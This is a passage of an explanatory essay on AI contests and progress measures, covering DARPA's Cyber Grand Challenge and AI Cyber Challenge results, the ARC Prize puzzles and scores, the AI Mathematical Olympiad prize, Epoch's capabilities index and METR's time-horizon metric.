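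During that year, companies that were not competing released much better language models. Every finalist used such models, so some of the gain came from outside the contest. The robot contests had also benefited from outside technology, such as faster processors, but none of it could do so much of the task by itself.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The 2016 final was held in Las Vegas on 4 August. Seven machines competed for nearly $4 million, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. They played a version of capture the flag, a game popular with security experts. Each machine maintained its own copy of the same programs, repaired the flaws it found, and earned points for proving that flaws remained in its opponents' copies.

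DARPA built an operating system called DECREE for the contest. A program running on it could request only seven services, such as sending or receiving data, whereas Linux offers several hundred, so an automatic analyser had far less to track. The programs were also new, so no machine could look up their flaws.

The score for each program in each round was

score = availability × security × evaluation

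Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no opponent proved a flaw in the machine's copy and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the machine proved flaws in more opponents' copies. A machine that did nothing therefore earned 2 of the 4 possible points (1 × 2 × 1) for any program in which no opponent proved a flaw.

This rule helps to explain how Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won despite being idle for almost a third of the contest. The blogger fuzyll (2016) points out in *the only winning move* that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data took too long to reach it. The programs it had already repaired stayed in service and kept earning points, and it finished about 3 per cent ahead of the runner-up. A score of this kind also depends on the opponents, so by Müller's test the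 contest could rank the seven machines but could not serve as a benchmark.

Mayhem then became the first machine to play in the capture-the-flag tournament for human teams at DEF CON, a hacker convention held the same week (DARPA 2016). The tournament also used DECREE, which suited Mayhem, but Mayhem still finished last of 15, not far behind the weakest human team. The result showed that the best machine in DARPA's contest was not yet as good as expert teams, even on a system simplified for machines, although those teams could use automatic tools of their own. ForAllSecure later sold the technology to customers including the US Department of Defense.

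### From program analysis to language models

The machines in the 2016 contest relied on purpose-built program analysis, including fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would send the program down each branch. ForAllSecure's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* compares fuzzing to guessing an answer quickly, and symbolic execution to solving the equation. Neither method uses the names and comments that help programmers understand what code is for, and the 2016 machines had only compiled code, which leaves most of these out.

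The 2025 finalists had the source code and combined general language models with the older tools. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven systems and found that every team ran many fuzzers in parallel. Most teams used language models to pick out suspicious code and to write test inputs in the format a program expects, and all used them to draft repairs. Ordinary software then checked each repair by rebuilding the program and rerunning the input that had triggered the flaw. Six teams also ran the project's own tests. The systems depended heavily on these checks because language models produce plausible mistakes.

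The teams differed in how much they relied on AI models. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, used them only where older tools fell short and avoided the most expensive models. Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech, ran eight different repair programs side by side in its system, Atlantis. A small academic team called All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain had AI write more than 90 per cent of its code.

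### Planted flaws and two rounds of results

The organisers took real projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl, and inserted new flaws modelled on old ones, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. Planting flaws helps with measurement because the organisers know how many there are to find, which nobody knows for ordinary software.

The table compares the two rounds, using results from AIxCC slides, DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

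| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Flaws that at least one team found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Flaws that at least one team repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found by the way | 1 | 18 |
| Budget per challenge | About $100 | $1,000 or more |
| Computing | DARPA's restricted set-up | Teams' own cloud systems |
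| Credit for repairing a flaw the team had not proved | No | Yes |

DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63. It also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws "identified", but the 43 repaired flaws are 68 per cent of all 63 and 80 per cent of the 54 that teams found. In the semifinal, teams repaired 15 of the 22 flaws they found, or 68 per cent. The repair rate for found flaws therefore rose only from 68 to 80 per cent, and most of the improvement was in finding flaws.

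These percentages pool all the teams' results, and no single system did nearly as well. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, found 28 flaws and repaired 19. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, report finding 28 flaws, six of them not planted by the organizers, and repairing 14. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report, lists 31 correct repairs. A project using only the best system could have expected it to repair about half of the planted flaws. Pooling does not explain the gain between rounds, though, since the semifinal pooled 42 teams and the final only seven.

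Conditions changed between the semifinal and the final, which explains some of the difference. In the final, teams had a larger budget and could now build custom models and control their own computers, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Each finalist also received $2 million to improve its system between the rounds. Zhang and colleagues add that the semifinal required a lot of engineering for each project, while the final used OSS-Fuzz, Google's standard format for testing open-source software. DARPA also held three unscored practice rounds.

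Team Atlanta won $4 million with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea. Much of this lead came from keeping its system running. The scored round lasted about 143 hours in seven phases, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working after the third and fourth phases, respectively. New challenges kept arriving, so a stopped system lost far more than Mayhem had in 2016. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied standard techniques reliably throughout could have finished in the top three. Several of them belong to Team Atlanta and so have a reason to emphasize reliability, but the activity records support their conclusion.

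### Real flaws and the cost of a repair

The count of real flaws depends on who checks and when. DARPA counted 18, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with repairs for 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers who checked the findings for the maintainers reproduced 27. But ordinary changes to the code had already removed some of these, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Others did not count as security problems under the affected project's own policy. The Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading office documents, tells users to expect any kind of error when they process a document, so it does not treat such errors as security flaws. Planted flaws avoid these disputes because the organisers decide beforehand what counts.

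DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compares this with bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a task costs money even if it produces nothing. According to Zhang and colleagues' records, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and language models. At $152 each, that is more than 2,300 tasks for 63 planted flaws.

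Each team's spending per correct repair is a more useful figure. It was about $2,100 for Trail of Bits, $3,300 for Team Atlanta and $5,400 for Fuzzing Brain, excluding salaries and the $2 million grants. These amounts are not high for repairs to important software, but they are 14 to 35 times DARPA's figure.

Costs from different projects are even harder to compare. David Brumley, who led the Mayhem team, told USENIX (2018) that an earlier project had found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each. That project counted causes of crashes and did not repair them, so the prices since then, which are hundreds of times higher, do not show that automatic security has become more expensive.

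### Better teams or better models?

Changing the model can change the result on the same task. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024) compared several models on the contest's version of Nginx, a widely used web server. Their success rates varied significantly, and the best was OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out the month after the semifinal. A team that switched to it would probably have improved its results.

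Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the final's 63 flaws, or 54 per cent, using standard fuzzing with no language model. The semifinalists had found 37 per cent of the flaws in their round. If the two sets of flaws were about equally hard to find, a technique that was already standard in 2024 would have beaten the whole semifinal field, given enough computing power and a convenient format. That would mean part of the rise between the two rounds did not require better models.

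Fuzzing found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of these to language models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system knew which code had recently changed and could concentrate on it. The 22 are 35 per cent of all 63 flaws, but they do not measure the effect of a year's progress in models, because the models of 2024 might have found some of them too.

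Repair depended more on outside models. Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, with a model released six months after the semifinal. Although nobody had adapted it to security work, it correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws, compared with 31 for Atlantis, for about $120 in model fees. The agent had an easier task because the researchers gave it proof of each flaw and counted the best of three runs. Even so, by the time of the final, anyone could buy much of the ability to repair flaws from a company that was not competing.

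Access to outside models cannot explain the differences among the finalists' scores. Every team could use the same models and had $50,000 of credit to spend on them, yet the scores ran from 9.6 to 392.8. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their credit. The ranking in the final therefore measures the teams fairly well, but the gain between rounds also reflects work by people outside the teams.

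An experiment could separate the two. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* holds the semifinal and final versions of all seven systems, so researchers could run each version with 2024 models and again with 2025 models, on the same flaws and with the same budget. Suppose the systems repaired the following shares of the flaws (the numbers are invented).

| | Models of 2024 | Models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
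| Systems of 2024 | 25% | 45% |
| Systems of 2025 | 40% | 68% |

The teams' work would then add 15 percentage points with the old models and 23 with the new ones. The better models would add 20 points in the old systems and 28 in the new ones. Eight points would appear only when both improved, and there would be no right way to divide them between the teams and the models. Even a perfect experiment may therefore give only a range for the teams' contribution.

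Nobody has published this experiment. Zhang and colleagues judged a controlled comparison of the teams' techniques too expensive for their study, and the contest's logs were too incomplete to substitute for one. Laboratories also withdraw old models from service, so the left-hand column becomes harder to fill every year. DARPA's organisers built a benchmark of models on the contest's tasks, but in March 2026 AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still listed its data as "coming soon" while the organisers dealt with undisclosed flaws.

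FuzzingBrain's leaderboard isolates the effect of the model by testing single models on about 40 tasks from the practice rounds, with the same tools and a one-hour limit. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) tests several designs for repair systems with two models on 19 of the contest's Java projects. Both models came out after the scored round, so the study can compare designs but cannot show how much models and system design each contributed to the gain between 2024 and 2025.

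On present evidence, better models probably account for much of the gain in repair and for the discovery of many flaws that fuzzing missed. Engineering, money and an easier format probably account for much of the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams technical support as well as usage credits, so the contest was not entirely separate from the laboratories. Kathleen Fisher said on DARPA's podcast that teams realised during the competition how much AI could add. The scores did not measure how much the contest taught security experts to use the new models, which may have been one of its larger effects.

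### Who uses the systems now

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology into real software. But more than half a year after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which had since shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams had published simpler versions that could run on one computer.

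Chin and colleagues, a group that includes members of Team Atlanta, wrote a common framework to solve this problem and moved Atlantis to it. They then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. By the time of Woeste's account, Team Atlanta had used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine. Fuzzing Brain had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of those flaws and fixed 36. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts both tools.

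The systems achieved these results on software that nobody had prepared for a contest, so their ability clearly transferred. But the teams that built the systems produced the results, and Woeste names no project whose maintainers routinely run one, so this is still some way short of deployment.

General models from the leading laboratories have taken over much of the same work on a far larger scale. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had used a version of its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, producing 23,019 findings. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and the projects had fixed 97. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes how even Trail of Bits, the 2025 runner-up, was by then using OpenAI's models on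 19 open-source projects.

Maintainers had fixed 6 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic reported and 58 per cent of those that Fuzzing Brain found. Many of Anthropic's reports were recent and there were 26 times as many, so the gap does not show that Fuzzing Brain's were better. The low share of Anthropic's flaws that had been fixed does suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. In August 2026 the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different people using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

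DARPA's organisers had foreseen part of this problem. They gave the most weight to repairs, and they multiplied each team's points on a challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Inaccurate submissions cost Theori 16.3 points and second place. But the rule was lenient, since a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6 per cent of its points. It also ignored duplicate proofs of the same flaw, and one system produced more than 1,200 for a single flaw before it crashed.

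Maintainers can't be so tolerant of bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving too many poor AI-written reports, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that he has since come to value AI tools for finding flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and sent only 99 checked reports to six projects.

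## The ARC Prize and the attempt to measure general ability

Each contest described so far set one kind of task, and people then argued about how far success would carry over to other tasks. The ARC Prize tries to test that transfer directly. Its organisers give AI systems unfamiliar puzzles, each with its own rule, and pay for programs that can work out the rules. Commercial models have now scored above 95 per cent on all three versions of the test. The organisers don't regard this as proof of general intelligence and are building a fourth version.

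### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared programs with people at chess or video games. Developers can give a program skill at a game by building in knowledge of it or by letting the program practise far more than any person could. A person has to learn chess to play it well, so good play is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a program may play well without that ability. Brooks later made much the same complaint about people who were impressed by running robots.

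Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Without its weights, his formula averages the following ratio over many tasks, for systems that reach a given level of skill:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

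Generalisation difficulty is how far the system must go beyond what it has already seen. All three quantities are amounts of information, which Chollet defined by the length of the shortest program that does a certain job. No general method can compute that length, so nobody can calculate a system's intelligence from the formula. Chollet instead designed his test to hold the formula's denominator roughly constant. The puzzles use no language and assume only what people seem to know from infancy, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples.

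### The puzzles and the prize rules

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. They are now known as ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The organisers define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and a test grid to which the solver must apply the same change. Here is an invented example, much smaller than the real puzzles.

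| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, black, black, black | red, red, red, red |
| Example 2 | black, blue, black, black | black, blue, blue, blue |
| Test | black, black, green, black | ? |

Extending the one bright colour to the right-hand edge fits both examples, so the answer is black, black, green, green. Filling the whole row with that colour fits only the first example, because the leftmost square in the second stays black. Copying an earlier answer doesn't work, because neither example contains green. The next puzzle will have a different rule. A solver that gets three of the four squares right gets no credit. Real grids typically have about 90 squares and can have up to 900.

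The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a grand prize of $600,000 for the first team to solve 85 per cent of 100 hidden puzzles. Entries had 12 hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection, and winners had to publish their code. The MindsAI team got the highest score, 55.5 per cent, but kept its method private and so received no prize.

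The limits changed the next year. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), entrants had four newer processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. The target stayed at 85 per cent, and the grand prize rose to $700,000.

### The record of the three versions

The table separates prize entrants from commercial models, which run on their makers' computers without the contest's limits. Most figures come from the organisers' reports. The latest figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and those for July 2026 are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

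| Version | Date | Best prize entrant | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | About 20% | 0% (GPT-3) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | 55.5% | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, at two levels of computing) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Contest had moved on | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Contest under way | 3% (o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 24.0% | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2026 | 91.3% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
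| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Contest began | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Contest under way | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Late 2026 | 72.6% | Standard setup: 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Adapted setup: 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The organisers test commercial models on a separate set of hidden puzzles, because a puzzle sent to a company's computers could leak.

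Chollet thought a typical person could solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without practice, and people take about 30 seconds on each. Language models did poorly on them for five years, even as the models grew much larger. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent. The organisers first estimated the cost at about $20 a puzzle. With roughly 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5 per cent, which implies a cost of more than $3,000 a puzzle.

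The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the earlier format, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take people about five minutes. More than 400 untrained people tried them. Every puzzle was solved by some of them, though the average test-taker got only about 60 per cent right. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent that December at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records 54 per cent at about $30 a puzzle for a system that the company Poetiq built around another firm's model. By July 2026 both GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were above 90 per cent. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

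**ARC-AGI-3.** This version, from March 2026, replaced puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each level as

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the median number among people who finished the level. The organisers cap the score slightly above 1 and give later levels more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

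Squaring the ratio makes progress look more abrupt than it is. A model that finishes every level but needs five times as many actions as a person scores 4 per cent, one that needs twice as many scores 25 per cent, and one that matches the person scores 100 per cent. The March scores were low even allowing for this. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first, at a fifth of human efficiency, scores about 0.3 per cent. The best model averaged 0.5 per cent, so it had hardly got past the introductory levels.

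The organisers say that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not imply that an ordinary person would finish them all. The baseline h excludes everyone who failed the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the original baseline as the second-best of ten players. Soon after launch, the organisers replaced this with the median of those who finished, which is easier to match.

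The change probably made little difference to the best models. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. Its best runs cost about $19,000 and $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 to $475 a game, whereas the organisers had paid people less than $18 a game, including a bonus for winning.

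### Why entrants and commercial models diverge

Much of the gap comes from the contest's limits. In late 2025 the best entrant spent $0.20 a puzzle, a tenth of what Opus 4.5 cost and far less than Poetiq's system. Entrants also can't call commercial models, because their programs run offline. A company that sells access to a model has little reason to publish it for a prize. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what it cost to achieve.

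By the end of 2026 the gap on ARC-AGI-2 had nearly closed. Yi-Chia Chen, working with an Austrian non-profit called the Fields Model Initiative, won the contest with 91.25 per cent. According to the group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, four of 3,543 teams passed 85 per cent, which nobody had done before under contest conditions. Commercial models had passed 90 per cent by July, so the entrants, whose deadline was 2 November, were at least three months behind them.

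A rise from 24 to 91 per cent in one year suggests that cheap, open methods improved greatly. But the teams are only partly responsible, because they build on open models that other organisations release. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge similarly built on commercial models. A different team, Tufa Labs, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 grand prize for that version is still unclaimed, although a commercial model has scored 100 per cent in one setup.

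Entrants also design their systems specifically for ARC. The foundation excludes software made for the test from its leaderboard of commercial models, arguing that the scores would measure the intelligence of the software's designers. It had seen how poorly such software could transfer from one game to another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when it used a program that Duke University researchers had written after studying a few of the games, and zero without the program. On another game, the model scored zero with or without it. By the foundation's standard, the contest results are poor evidence of general ability, although the contest exists to encourage it. They do show what open research can achieve on one kind of problem within a small budget.

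The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize followed a similar pattern. XTX Markets, a trading firm, founded it in 2023 and offered $5 million for an openly shared model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. XTX also held smaller contests under limits like those of the ARC Prize. A team from NVIDIA won the second, in spring 2025, by solving 34 of 50 problems. The organisers then tested o3 on 50 problems from the same contest, and it solved 47.

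That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad itself. Neither company released its model, so neither qualified for the prize. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an open model that met the same standard in November, about four months later. The length of such a lag depends on how large a model the entrants can run. In summer 2026, a much smaller open model from the Fields Model Initiative reached only bronze standard on Olympiad problems.

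### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100 per cent in the adapted one. The games and the model were the same, but the software connecting them handled the model's memory differently.

In the standard setup, the model can carry notes from one move to the next, but the software discards the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and compresses it when it becomes too long, using features that the model's maker provides to all its customers. OpenAI had complained about the difference in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, when GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in the official test and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings.

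ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest the gap was mostly due to memory. Across six levels of reasoning effort, the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. If the model had been unable to work out the games, keeping its reasoning would not have helped so much, and extra effort should have mattered in both setups. The adapted runs were also more than three times as fast and used about half as much text on games the model solved in both setups.

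OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent score to declare the start of the AGI era. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the connecting software had produced the number. This is only partly right, because the software, unlike the Duke program, contained no strategies for the games, and the model still had to discover the rules itself. The adapted setup is also closer to the human one, since people who take the test remember why they made their last move. Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers and were not developed for the test, if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

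The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. It can reverse a ranking based on the best published scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent there and 97.5 per cent in its adapted setup. The adapted score is more relevant to a buyer who will use the maker's own memory features.

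### Does passing show general ability?

The case that the ARC tests measure general ability rests partly on timing. The foundation points out that scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose as language models got larger, but rose at once when models began to reason before answering. Coding agents that could do long, real tasks followed within about a year, as scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose. A test that detects an important change early is measuring something useful. In the games, GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own compact notation for the positions of objects and the effects of its moves, which looks more like working out rules than remembering answers.

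Scores have also risen faster on each new version. Commercial models took five years to pass 85 per cent on the first version, at most 16 months on the second, and less than six months on the third, in the adapted setup. As with the earlier acceleration argument, the effort did not stay constant. The prize fund grew from $20,000 to $2 million, and AI companies began to cite ARC scores when launching new models, which gave them a reason to train for the test.

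Critics reply that each version measures one more skill that developers can train for, and the strongest evidence for this comes from the organisers themselves. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzle data, although nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC. They concluded that models had probably trained heavily on such puzzles, whether or not their makers intended it. Chollet had warned in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which people can generate new practice data at will. Developers can do this for his own puzzles by having a model invent new ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times over.

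A tiny model can also do well on the first version. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that learned only from ARC data, in about four hours of training and testing on one processor. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, close to the lower of o3's scores on hidden puzzles. Such a score therefore doesn't require broad ability. But the same design solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, while the large commercial models do well on both versions and on much else besides, so the same ARC-AGI-1 score can be good evidence of general ability in a large model and almost none in the small one.

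Tests that developers have not seen are more informative. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and it scored 30.2 per cent, nearly four times the previous record. The researcher Guanghan Ning also tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used, and a single private test is limited evidence.

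*PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid for an ARC-AGI-1 task has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. The original scoring can't show this because it checks only the final grid.

Critics also take the need for new versions as a sign that the test did not measure what it was meant to. If ARC-AGI-1 had measured general ability, they argue, o3 should not have dropped from 87.5 per cent on it to 3 per cent on the next version. The o3 of May 2025 was not quite the same system, but that difference cannot explain so large a drop. Nor, on this argument, should GPT-5.6 have scored above 90 per cent on the first two versions and 7.8 per cent on the third. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that contrast both "scandalously bad and scandalously good".

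This argument is weaker than it looks because the organisers design every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so they look for the tasks that current models do worst. Low first scores are to be expected from that method, even if general ability is rising steadily. The drops do show that passing one version is little evidence of how well AI handles the tasks on which it is weakest.

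The organisers have fairly consistently declined to treat a high score as proof of AGI. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy puzzles. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. It describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people, which will need new tests for as long as there is a gap. The foundation did expect the gap to last longer, because it thought AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. It acknowledges that this was wrong.

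On that account, failing a version of the test shows something AI can't yet do, and passing it shows that this particular weakness has gone, but neither result measures the overall level of general ability. In his 2019 paper, Chollet wanted a test's designers to measure how well success on it predicts success at a range of real-world tasks. The foundation has instead pointed to examples, including the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of blow-up in the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which AI helped produce in 2026. Those proofs are better evidence of broad ability than any ARC score, but they don't show how closely ARC scores are related to broad ability.

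The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Publishing examples would let developers train on imitations of them. Keeping the format secret and testing each model only once would make the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders could not check what the test measures.

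## Contests compared with other measures of progress

Contests rarely score entrants on the same scale for long. The ARC Prize replaced its puzzles in 2025 and again in 2026, and RoboCup changes its rules almost every year. Researchers who want a continuous record have developed other measures, some of which also cover reliability, cost or daily use. Few of these measures test a complete machine away from the people who built it.

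### Merged benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model an ability A, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

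This lets Epoch connect old tests to new ones using models that were run on both. OpenAI's o3, for example, did far worse on the second version of ARC than on the first. Under the formula, a drop like that is evidence that the second test is harder, so Epoch can keep using the same scale.

In November 2026 Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch had calculated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, five points is roughly four months of progress. The scale has no natural zero, so the gain can't meaningfully be expressed as a percentage.

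According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, benchmark scores can be merged into one index because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. This correlation is weaker evidence for a single general ability than it seems. Children's height and vocabulary are also correlated, because both increase with age, and newer models may similarly be better at most things because their developers worked on most things. Epoch AI also warns of "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. This is another example of Müller's measure-target confusion, although a developer has to raise many scores to raise a merged index much.

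Epoch has made one direct check against ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One office is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a record score is ready for a job.

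### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs each model six times on every task. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve of the form

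P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

Like miles per failure, the time horizon avoids the threshold effect, because a model that can't finish a week-long project still gets a figure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months.

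The last of those figures is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left little to set an upper limit. METR had just raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but the new suite still had relatively few that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

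The tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to limits that METR itself admits: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize a single mistake, whereas one mistake could end a run in a desert race. Witkin adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

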